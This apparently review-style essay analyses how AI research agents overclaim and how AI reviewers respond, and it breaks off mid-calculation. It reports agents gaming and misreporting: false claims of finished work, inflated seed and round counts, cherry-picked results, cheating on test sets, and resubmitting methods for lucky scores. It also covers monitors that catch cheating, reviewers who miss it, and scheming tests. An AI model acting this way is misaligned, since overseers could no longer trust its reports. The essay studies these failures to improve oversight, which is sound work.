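All three made the same mistake. The agents measured the share of photons that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event, counting from the first photon to the last. At 10 metres, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which the agents attributed to electrons producing a sharper initial burst of light. But when Eulig counted the photons in the first nanosecond, muons had the sharper burst, with a share of 0.37 compared with 0.17 for electrons. Electron events contain far more photons, so a few late ones stretch the total duration, and most of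 the light then falls within the first fifth or quarter. The agents' measure depended on the number of photons, and the difference disappeared at 25 metres, where a reader who believed their explanation would have expected the method to keep working.

Agents that were cautious about scope still made this error. Eulig notes that an agent can correctly say where its method works and still be wrong about why. An agent can apparently also check a claim that someone else supplied and fail to check its own. Eulig gave five agents background information containing a false statement, and all five rejected the statement because their data disagreed with it. In the same run, one of them then chose a different measure and justified it by citing a natural spread in arrival times of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73.

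Eulig classified the runs alone, and 28 runs of one task can't show how common the problem is. The main model is also several versions old. But this kind of overclaim would pass most of the checks in *Into the Unknown*, since the numbers are real and the code does what the paper describes. An alignment paper could make the same mistake by correctly reporting that a training method reduces deception but giving the wrong reason. A developer might then rely on that reason when applying the method to a larger model.

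### Two papers that gave up their best claims

Unlike some other studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* did not find agents making their results look better in its two case studies. The researchers call these shadow evaluations because the agent works on the same question as the human authors who later grade its paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model no longer resemble its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, along with $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments.

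The human authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and the impenetrable writing. However, the researchers read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. In a repeat of the second question, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its hypotheses and also reported a negative result. Seven of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick results.

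Claude Opus 4.8 is also one of the six models that failed the integrity check on every paper in *Into the Unknown*. The difference is probably partly due to what the researchers were looking for, since a search for hidden or distorted results would not necessarily turn up a wrong number of training rounds. The different set-up may also have helped. The main agent handed work to subordinate agents, which misreported or invented results five times. It caught all five before the final draft because the researchers had specifically told it to double-check the subordinate agents' work. Two papers are too few to show that this instruction explains the difference, but a developer could easily test it.

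The papers still contained overclaims. In the study on detecting changes in data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Negative results can be as overstated as positive ones, and the overstatement may be harder to spot because it sounds modest. It could also be more dangerous in safety research, where "we found no sign of deception with these tests" can easily become "the model is not deceptive".

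The agents were also selective about the reviews they cited. They could send drafts to several AI reviewers, one of which recommended accepting early versions while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave too much weight to the favourable review and cited it as important context in their final reports. When reviewers criticised the basic design of a study, the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more accurate but harder to read. David Africa, who reviewed the study on personas, found the text so hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

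### Carelessness or a bias towards success

Poor research skill is the simplest explanation for many of these failures, but not all. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight typical AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the best human attempts, reaching the same scores with less than half the compute. Yet 11 of its 15 papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check. The two findings are compatible because *TasteVal* doesn't test whether a model can keep track of hundreds of files for hours and then describe them correctly. It has a separate agent write the code and report the outcomes, and it judges the model by a score.

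Bad record-keeping could therefore explain much of what the judge found. If it were the whole explanation, the errors should make the work look worse about as often as they make it look better. The examples Alfaqeeh and colleagues give mostly make it look better, such as reporting 400 rounds instead of 320 and ten seeds instead of nine. But they chose those examples as illustrations, and the benchmark's categories don't record whether an error makes the work look better or worse. Someone could count this from the public files to test whether bad record-keeping is enough to explain the errors.

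Even if the errors clearly tended to be flattering, that would not prove that the models are biased towards looking successful. An agent that planned ten seeds, lost one run to a crash and wrote the paper from its plan would overstate its work without any such bias. Plans describe complete experiments, so copying from them will nearly always overstate what was done. The "41/41" check went wrong in much the same way, because the agent compared its work with a list that already contained the mistake. If copying from plans is the main cause, the wrong figures in the papers should usually match those in the agents' plans.

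The selection in InnovationEval is harder to attribute to carelessness, because the agents' notes show that they knew what they were doing. They could have learned this from weak graders in training or from the human papers in their training data. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the agents gave up attractive claims although they knew that reviewers would grade the result. The evidence best fits a mixture in which careless reporting accounts for most mismatches between paper and record, and agents try to look successful mainly when there is a score to maximise. No experiment has separated the two causes by giving the same agent the same problem with and without a reward for a good result.

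### Whether newer models do better

*Into the Unknown* reports that the newest models from two companies did much better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 passed 60% of the integrity questions and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90%, while the number of papers that did not match their code fell from 12 to five. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the full check on six papers and GPT-6 Astra on 11. With 15 papers per model, that difference alone could be luck, but the counts of mismatches, contradicted numbers and false claims of completed work also fell.

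The newer Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse on integrity than Claude Opus 4.8, although it did better on the scientific rubric. Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent and found that those from longer runs were no more accurate than those from shorter ones. Some of the gap between companies may come from the software around the models. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the program meant to check submissions for completeness was much more likely to fail to run for some of the Claude agents.

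GPT-6 Astra's record may also be partly due to its shorter reports, which give it fewer chances to get a number wrong. The four of its papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could process averaged about 28 decimal numbers, percentages and similar figures each, while every other agent averaged more than 100. But the number of figures can't fully explain the agents' records, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged about 104, yet six of GPT-5.6 Sol's papers passed and none of Claude Opus 4.8's did.

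Earlier figures are hard to compare with the 84% of papers that failed in *Into the Unknown*. In 2025, MLR-Bench, a benchmark in which agents choose and carry out their own machine-learning projects, found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of the tasks given to coding agents, according to Lee and colleagues. The two rates are close, but inventing a result is much worse than miscounting seeds, and the newer benchmark sets longer and harder problems.

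OpenAI's 29% rate of false completion claims for GPT-5.5 doesn't provide a baseline either, because those tasks were impossible and the only honest answer was to admit failure. In *Into the Unknown*, an agent could do the work, and a paper was counted if it contained even one false statement. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol made false claims of completed work in four of its 15 papers and GPT-6 Astra in one. To learn whether the tendency to claim unfinished work is complete is weakening, developers would have to give each new model the same impossible tasks, with the same instructions, and publish the rates together.

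## How AI reviewers respond to overstated papers

Most AI reviewers receive only the manuscript, so they have to rely on the writer's account of what the agent did. The AI judge in *Into the Unknown* was an exception because it had the agents' code and logs. Experiments suggest that a paper's wording affects AI reviewers' scores, though the effect varies a lot between models.

### What an AI reviewer reads and returns

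*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) uses a typical set-up. Guo gave twenty recent models the official review form and the main text of papers submitted to the ICLR conference, without the authors' names. Each model returned lists of strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, three sub-scores, and a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance).

AAAI, another AI conference, used a more elaborate system in 2025 to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, and criticised its own review before finishing it. The reviews cost less than $1 per paper and contained no scores, and every paper also had human reviewers. The system could run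 Python code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work, but it was given only the submitted paper.

A reviewer that can't check a statement has little to judge it by except its wording. In papers by careful scientists, confident wording often accompanies strong results, so a model that learned from such papers may treat confidence as a sign of quality and judge overstated papers too favorably. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, suggests a related reason for leniency. Most published papers report positive results, so a model trained on them may have a poor idea of what failure looks like. Lee proposes experiments to test this but has not run them.

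AI reviews are also common at conferences that did not request them. Lee cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, that 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. Detectors make mistakes, but some reviewers also admit to using AI. Guo cites a survey at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, in which 22.5% of reviewers who were forbidden to use language models said they had used one. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of 63 AI conferences as of May 2026. Thirteen banned AI in reviewing, 32 allowed some uses, mostly help with language, and 17 had no policy. Authors therefore often can't know whether a model reviewed their paper, or which model.

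### Confident wording and review scores

*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a small early test in which the researchers took one paper and added sentences to its abstract and conclusion that exaggerated its contribution and contained no data. GPT-4o then scored each version five times on a scale from 0 to 100. The original averaged 85.8 and the altered version 88.4.

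Li and colleagues conclude that exaggerated language influences AI reviewers, but their test is weak evidence for this. Two of the five scores for the altered version were 85, the same as the lowest score for the original. The gap between the averages is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be chance, and a result from a single paper may not hold for others. In another of their tests, the reviewer answered a question about a paper's importance essentially the same way whether it had the whole paper or only the title and abstract. If that is common, an overstated abstract could affect an AI review more than the paper's results do.

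A much larger experiment supports part of their conclusion. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (*Style over Substance?*, 2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of which had been accepted. They told it to keep the scope, evidence and meaning of every claim. Six models then reviewed both versions.

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Same score |
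|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% |

The difference sometimes changed the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

These results show a penalty for caution more clearly than a reward for boldness. Compared with the original papers, the cautious versions scored lower with all six reviewers, but the confident versions scored significantly higher with only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3. The cautious versions also contained about nine times as many hedges as the originals, which is more than most scientists would use. "May reduce deception" is also a weaker claim than "reduces deception", so a reviewer could reasonably value it less.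 The paper's abstract therefore goes a little too far in stating that reviewers "systematically reward confident rhetoric" regardless of content. However, in a separate experiment on 120 submissions, assertive claims of novelty generally raised scores above those of the originals, though the effect varied between models (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026, *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*).

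Kousha and Thelwall's own study covers many more fields. About 17% of its 99,245 articles, all from the UK's national research assessment, had a phrase such as "the first attempt" in the abstract. ChatGPT scored those with such a phrase 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of them probably were more original, and the study can't separate the effect of wording from that of content. For human reviewers, *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) found no detectable effect of promotional words in 124,000 ICLR reviews.

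Reviewers seem to treat a plain statement of limitations differently from a hedge in every sentence. Guo deleted the limitations and negative results from 21 papers, and made comparison versions by deleting the same amount of background text. The models then estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions. Papers without the limitations ranked about one point lower, a difference that could be due to chance, so removing limitations gave no advantage. The newer Claude models listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 50% to 67% of their reviews, compared with 18% for Claude Opus 4.6.

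*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* also provides evidence against the idea that AI reviewers simply prefer bold writing. Two AI reviewers criticised GPT-6 Astra's defensive rewrites of paragraphs for excessive caution more often than its plainer rewrites, but gave the defensive ones higher scores. Human readers found the defensive versions harder to read. An agent that wants a good review therefore has little reason to hide what it did not test, at least from these reviewers, but it may have a reason to remove "may" and "suggests" from its main claims.

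A reviewer can also notice a problem and still give a good score. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *BadScientist* that AI reviewers often recommended accepting unsound papers even after flagging concerns about their integrity. Guo measured a similar gap on ordinary submissions. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 22 papers and rated 82% of them as worth accepting. Guo then removed the scores and recommendations from these reviews and asked the same model to rate the papers again. It accepted 36% when it saw only the criticisms and 64% when it also had the paper. Anyone who uses AI reviews to look for overclaims should therefore read the listed weaknesses and give less weight to the score.

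### Reviewers inside an agent's own project

Agents also use AI reviewers to check work in progress. In the April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how this went in his own projects. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often as agents that worked alone for long periods on difficult tasks. The models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated and did not make this clear in their reports.

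Greenblatt once had several agents work on the same problem and asked another to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach looked much better than the rest only because it cheated. The merging agent did not point this out, and he wasted time having it tune the combined version. When he asked about cheating, the agent identified it immediately. In other work, he similarly found that agents that had skipped part of a task rarely mentioned it, but typically admitted it when he asked whether they had followed all the instructions.

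Adding a separate AI reviewer helped, and on fairly simple work it gave him a reasonable picture of what the agents had done. On harder work, reviewers sometimes believed write-ups that claimed more than the agents had achieved. This occasionally happened even when reviewers were told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved, and they were much more likely to miss it without such instructions. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews less critical.

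Greenblatt also found that a reviewer's assessment could be surprisingly poorly correlated with real progress, partly because runs in which agents cheated and overstated their work got less done but looked better. This is probably his most worrying observation for automated research. If a developer runs many agents and keeps the projects with the best reviews, they could end up favouring the runs that a careful human would throw out.

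Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If the grader can't tell a finished job from one that merely looks finished, training rewards the appearance. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it consists mostly of learned habits rather than deliberate sabotage. He attributes the review failures to both gullible reviewers and exaggerated write-ups. His explanation about grading fits the training run that Wang and colleagues describe, in which a lax judge rewarded false claims of success. But Greenblatt did not test it, and he concedes that some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability.

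He gave about a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be a main obstacle to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear. Both forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work, as is the case in much of alignment research.

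The year is not over, but the jump in integrity from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 in *Into the Unknown* is early evidence of improvement in one model family. However, the benchmark did not include the two models Greenblatt used.

He describes only his own experience and doesn't count how often each problem occurred. He points out that his tasks were unusually hard and unlike most people's use of these models, which probably made the problems more common and easier to see. Some people told him that overselling was less of a problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He estimates that his workarounds, a mix of prompts and extra reviews tailored to each problem, solved roughly 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one.

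### How AI reviewers compare with human ones

Until recently, the main complaint about AI reviewers was that they were too lenient. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four accepted almost every paper, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. The conference itself had accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions, but this comparison is fair only if the 137 manuscripts were typical. Verma links the leniency to training on human feedback, which may favour tolerance and kindness over criticism, but the study did not test this.

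Fichtl and colleagues found similar leniency in 50 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and two open-weight models gave 7.9. GPT-5 ranked the papers in roughly the same order as the humans, with a correlation of 0.62, but the open-weight models' scores had almost no relation to the human ones.

The newest models are often harsher than people. In Guo's main sample, 31% of human reviewers' ratings were on the accept side of the scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 82% of the papers, while Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 12%. Google's models show a similar drop, from 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. An AI review score therefore means little unless the reader knows which model version produced it.

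A harsh reviewer is not necessarily better at detecting overclaims. GPT models wrote that a paper's claims exceeded its evidence in 50% to 79% of their reviews, compared with 17% to 33% for Gemini models. The GPT models may be catching more overclaims, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also gave one of the two lowest ratings in 34 of 40 reviews of award-winning papers, so the complaint may be routine. A researcher could test this by giving the models an accurate paper and a version with known overclaims, then comparing how often they object to each.

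AI reviewers caught inconsistencies in papers at Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 with AI systems as main authors and reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed 253 papers. All three pointed out that one submission's abstract did not match its content. Among other problems, the paper contradicted itself about which biomarker best predicted patients' outcomes. In another case, a reviewer pointed out that a model's fit was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in the table.

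A reviewer can find errors of this kind without the code or logs, but selective reporting is harder to detect. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or picked out the positive results. Gemini was also far more generous overall. On the 79 papers that a human expert also reviewed, its scores differed from the human's by an average of 2.73 points on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5. Bianchi and colleagues give examples but don't count the overclaims that each reviewer caught or missed. Several human co-authors reported that the models they worked with had overstated weak findings.

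Human reviewers are an unreliable standard for comparison because they often let spin reach publication, as the clinical trials with failed outcomes showed, and they agree poorly with one another. Across 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. On 99 of these papers, Claude Opus 5.5's ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, and it concerns the papers' overall merit rather than whether they overclaim.

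In an optional survey of committee members in the AAAI trial, 46.6% of respondents agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher for finding technical errors and lower for keeping minor issues in proportion. If a reviewer gives a wrong caption as much weight as an unsupported conclusion, readers can miss the overclaim in a long list of concerns. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per paper, compared with 11 for a human reviewer, but covered only 46% of the concerns about essential matters that humans had raised.

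### When writers learn from reviewers' scores

Some projects, including The AI Scientist, use AI reviewers to compare versions of a research agent. When developers use review scores to choose which drafts or agents to keep, any weakness in the reviewer affects the writing. If the reviewer marks down cautious wording, the papers they keep will be less cautious and score higher, and developers may mistake the higher scores for better research.

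The experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggests how strong this pressure could be. If a developer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose between a confident and a cautious write-up of the same work, and broke ties at random, the confident one would win 67% of the time (40% plus half of the 54% that tied). If the developer then trained an agent on these choices, and the agent initially wrote 20% of its papers in the confident style, that share would rise to about 81%, according to the formula for training on human feedback with β at 0.25. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the confident version would win 56% of the time and the share would rise to about 40%.

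This calculation assumes that the cautious alternative is as heavily hedged as in the experiment, so real effects would probably be smaller. A confident paper doesn't necessarily overclaim. But a reviewer with only the manuscript often can't tell whether the results justify the confidence, so the training would reward it either way.

Revising a paper can raise its AI review scores even when the underlying research doesn't change. Kousha and Thelwall cite two studies from 2026 that found this. Yang and colleagues changed the presentation of more than 500 preprints but kept the methods and results the same, and AI review scores rose. Kaneko used AI review scores to guide revisions of 640 manuscripts, and ratings from three models rose without any change to the research.

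Revising in response to AI reviews can also improve a paper. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that such revisions raised ratings from human evaluators as well as from AI reviewers. Written reviews may help more than scores because a review can identify a missing comparison for the writer to add, while a score only shows which version the reviewer liked better.

There is much less evidence about the effects of training an agent on review scores over a long period. The revision experiments changed individual papers but did not train the model that wrote them. The training run with a lax judge comes closest, but its model was not writing research papers. Greenblatt had the impression that reviewers judged a project less accurately when the agents had already used periodic reviews to steer it, even if the final review worked somewhat differently. If he is right, adding another AI reviewer at the end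 would not fully restore an independent check.

An AI reviewer may be more likely to accept overstated claims when the paper was written by a model from the same family. Guo and Macharla Vasu and colleagues both cite earlier research on self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour text by themselves or related models, though that research concerned other kinds of judging. *LLM-REVal* found a broader bias: AI reviewers gave inflated scores to papers with the style of AI writing. Using a reviewer from another company would not remove that bias. Related models may also share mistaken beliefs. If an agent misreads an experiment because of something it learned in training, a reviewer with similar training may find the same misreading convincing, and changing the paper's style would not help.

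It is still unclear how much self-preference distorts AI reviews of research papers. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra graded papers by its own family, and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed that the OpenAI agents' papers had the fewest integrity failures. But both judges had the code and logs, so style was less able to affect their results than in a review of the manuscript alone.

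## Overclaiming in automated alignment research and safety assessments

In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which agents worked on alignment problems scored by fixed tests, and in both the agents outscored human researchers. Confident wording can't change these scores the way it can sway a reviewer, and the scores are mostly sound. It is much harder to work out what they mean for alignment, and overclaims arise in that interpretation, whether in the summary of one study or in a safety assessment that combines many.

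### 97% against 23%

The agents in the April study worked on weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model plays the part of human supervisors, and a stronger model plays the part of a future AI system that is more capable than they are. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, many of them wrong, and researchers measure how much of its potential it still reaches:

recovered share = (strong model's result with the weak teacher − weak model's result) / (strong model's result with correct answers − weak model's result)

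If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong model, trained on correct answers, were right 80% of the time, a recovered share of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and a share of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models and a dataset of chat answers, where the task was to predict which of two answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total and could invent new methods, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person.

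The 0.97 is probably also a little too high. Agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between versions. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out correct answers by changing their answer to a single question and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but even honest agents will favour methods that happen to suit the test questions.

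Results on other data are more informative. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on a maths dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset, still double the human result there. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on maths and made the coding results worse.

The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but according to the full account it was a different method, which had recovered 0.78 on the chat data. So the trial doesn't show that the winning method fails on a production model, and the summary's error makes the agents' work look worse than the evidence does. Wen and colleagues suspect that they obtained the model's preferences too crudely, and they warn that agents tend to exploit features of the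 particular models and data they work with.

### Ten alignment failures

The August study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model. Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score when results are uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gets 40%, and a method that brings no improvement on one or more benchmarks gets zero.

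For each of the ten failures, the agents found methods that raised the score, and the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents had never seen. This is the study's strongest result, because nobody had used the held-out benchmarks to pick the methods. The held-out tests vary in difficulty, though. For prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model processes, the test used a new setting where the model used tools. For power seeking, the test used more games from the same collection the agents had been optimising for.

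Testing on several benchmarks was essential. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. An agent could have reported the 70.9% result accurately, with no statistical errors, and still have been wrong to conclude that its method reduces prompt injection.

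Even with several benchmarks, better scores don't translate directly into safer behaviour. Chen and colleagues also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. For deception, the untrained model averaged 7.5 and the winning method about 5.7, about 28% of the way to a perfect 1. Yet in the benchmark run that Anthropic presents in its public summary, the agents closed 82% of the deception gap. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 in the audit, about as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, and they leave open whether the benefit really levels off.

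The summary's most striking comparison is between agents, which closed 85% of the deception gap, and human researchers, who closed 20%. The 85% is the agents' best result, averaged over several runs, while the 20% is the average of proposals from six researchers. Elsewhere the summary reports that Claude's best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed well over half the gap. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. Both Anthropic and Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison.

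Anthropic also states that the agents' methods worked "without degrading capabilities". The methods had to pass a check on general knowledge, school mathematics and precise instruction-following. Scores on the instruction test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed because the check, with 200 test prompts, only detects drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. This estimate assumes the results are independent, which is not fully true because they share test prompts. An appendix to the original report explains this, and the later version of the paper claims only that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

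In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably somewhat inflated, because the agent had used the same kind of audit to choose among more than 50 attempts. Anthropic calls the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure because it needed so few training examples. But production training must do much more than fix ten measured failures, and Chen and colleagues caution in the later version that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

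| Headline | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents recover 97% of the gap, researchers 23% | A large gain on one chat dataset with two small models | Whether the winning method helps a production model |
| Agents mitigate ten alignment failures | Better results than the untrained models on benchmarks and held-out tests, and in most audits | How the models would behave in real use, or after much more training |
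| Agents outperform 28 experienced researchers | The best of many tested methods beats ideas that their authors could not test | Who would win with equal time and feedback |
| Capabilities are preserved | No collapse on three tests | Smaller losses, and any loss on other skills |
| A weaker model nearly matches production alignment training | Similar scores on an audit of ten failures | Everything else that production training is for |

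### The best of 150 noisy scores

Chen and colleagues also caution that luck inflates the agents' result for each failure, because that result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

This bias is easy to estimate if the noise follows a bell curve. Suppose all 150 methods truly close 50% of the gap, but their scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points because the test is short and training is partly random. The best of the 150 scores will be about 2.65 standard deviations too high on average, so the winner will appear to close nearly 61% of the gap. If someone tested it again on new questions, its score would fall back to about 50%.

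Human proposals benefit from the same luck, but much less, because there are fewer of them. The best of six equally good ideas would score 55%, which is about 1.27 standard deviations too high. The agents would then lead by more than five points even if their ideas were no better.

Real methods are not equally good, of course, and the more they differ, the more of the winner's lead is genuine. If the methods' true quality also follows a bell curve, the average excess in the winning score is:

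2.65 × noise² / √(noise² + spread in true quality²)

With noise of 4 points and a spread in quality of 12 points, the bias is about 3.4 points instead of 10.6. A bias of that size could reverse the result of a close comparison, but it couldn't produce a score of 82% by itself. It also doesn't affect the finding that the top method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks.

Some agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the 39 became a reported result, but the true rate of cheating may be higher than the 2.4% that the monitor caught.

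Open-ended work gives agents more room to exploit chance in this way. When agents had to gather evidence for a blog post and an AI judge scored each version, they quickly noticed that the scores varied at random. They then resubmitted almost the same text until one version got a high score, and the post barely improved. Reminding agents to do good research made little difference when their original instruction was to maximise the score. The researchers had also told the agents which conclusion to argue for, which may have made the problem worse.

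A measurable goal doesn't entirely prevent overclaiming. In a run scored by accuracy on hidden data, the best score can rise steadily while some agents are only exploiting random variation in the score, and a researcher who looks at the curve will think the run went well. Agents have done some of their best work when a badly designed test gave them all top marks almost immediately. They could no longer improve their scores, so they built harder tests and used those to improve their methods. These are only a few runs, but they suggest that a rising score is weak evidence of what agents are doing.

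### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In a paper published between the two Anthropic studies, Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, people can verify success and experts agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such clear criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can fully specify the criteria. Problems arise with fuzzy tasks that people judge badly.

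By this standard, raising a benchmark score is a crisp task, while deciding what the score implies about a deployed model is a fuzzy one. The two are hard to separate because an agent that tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the result. Each decision can affect the conclusion even if every number is correct.

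Human scientists make bad judgements too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to give up the idea. They could correct the mistake because their ideas were easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not have the same chance, since a developer might learn that a safety assessment was wrong only after releasing a misaligned system.

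Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder to catch when agents do the research. One reason, which the experiments on human feedback partly support, is that training agents on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. In their example, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", where the model under test might see the name. This kind of mistake is easy to check for, but only after someone has thought of it.

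Reviewers with hundreds of papers to read will also check each one less carefully. If agents begin to design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all the work that relies on it. Eventually, agents may produce arguments that people can't follow at all, though this is still speculative. Wen and colleagues could understand the methods their agents invented, and checking those methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

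Bowkis and colleagues concede that people can catch many of the current errors fairly easily. The failures in *Into the Unknown*, such as a wrong number of seeds or training rounds, were mostly easy to catch, at least for a judge with access to the logs. Whether agents' errors will become harder to catch than human ones is an empirical question, and Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to study it. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help.

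### Ten studies with one assumption

A safety assessment can overclaim even if every paper behind it is accurate. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. Together they look convincing, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an assessor initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model passes each study 80% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time, so each pass doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the studies are independent, ten passes raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%.

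Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the shared assumption is false, and that in this case unsafe models pass each study as often as safe ones do. The chance of ten passes is then:

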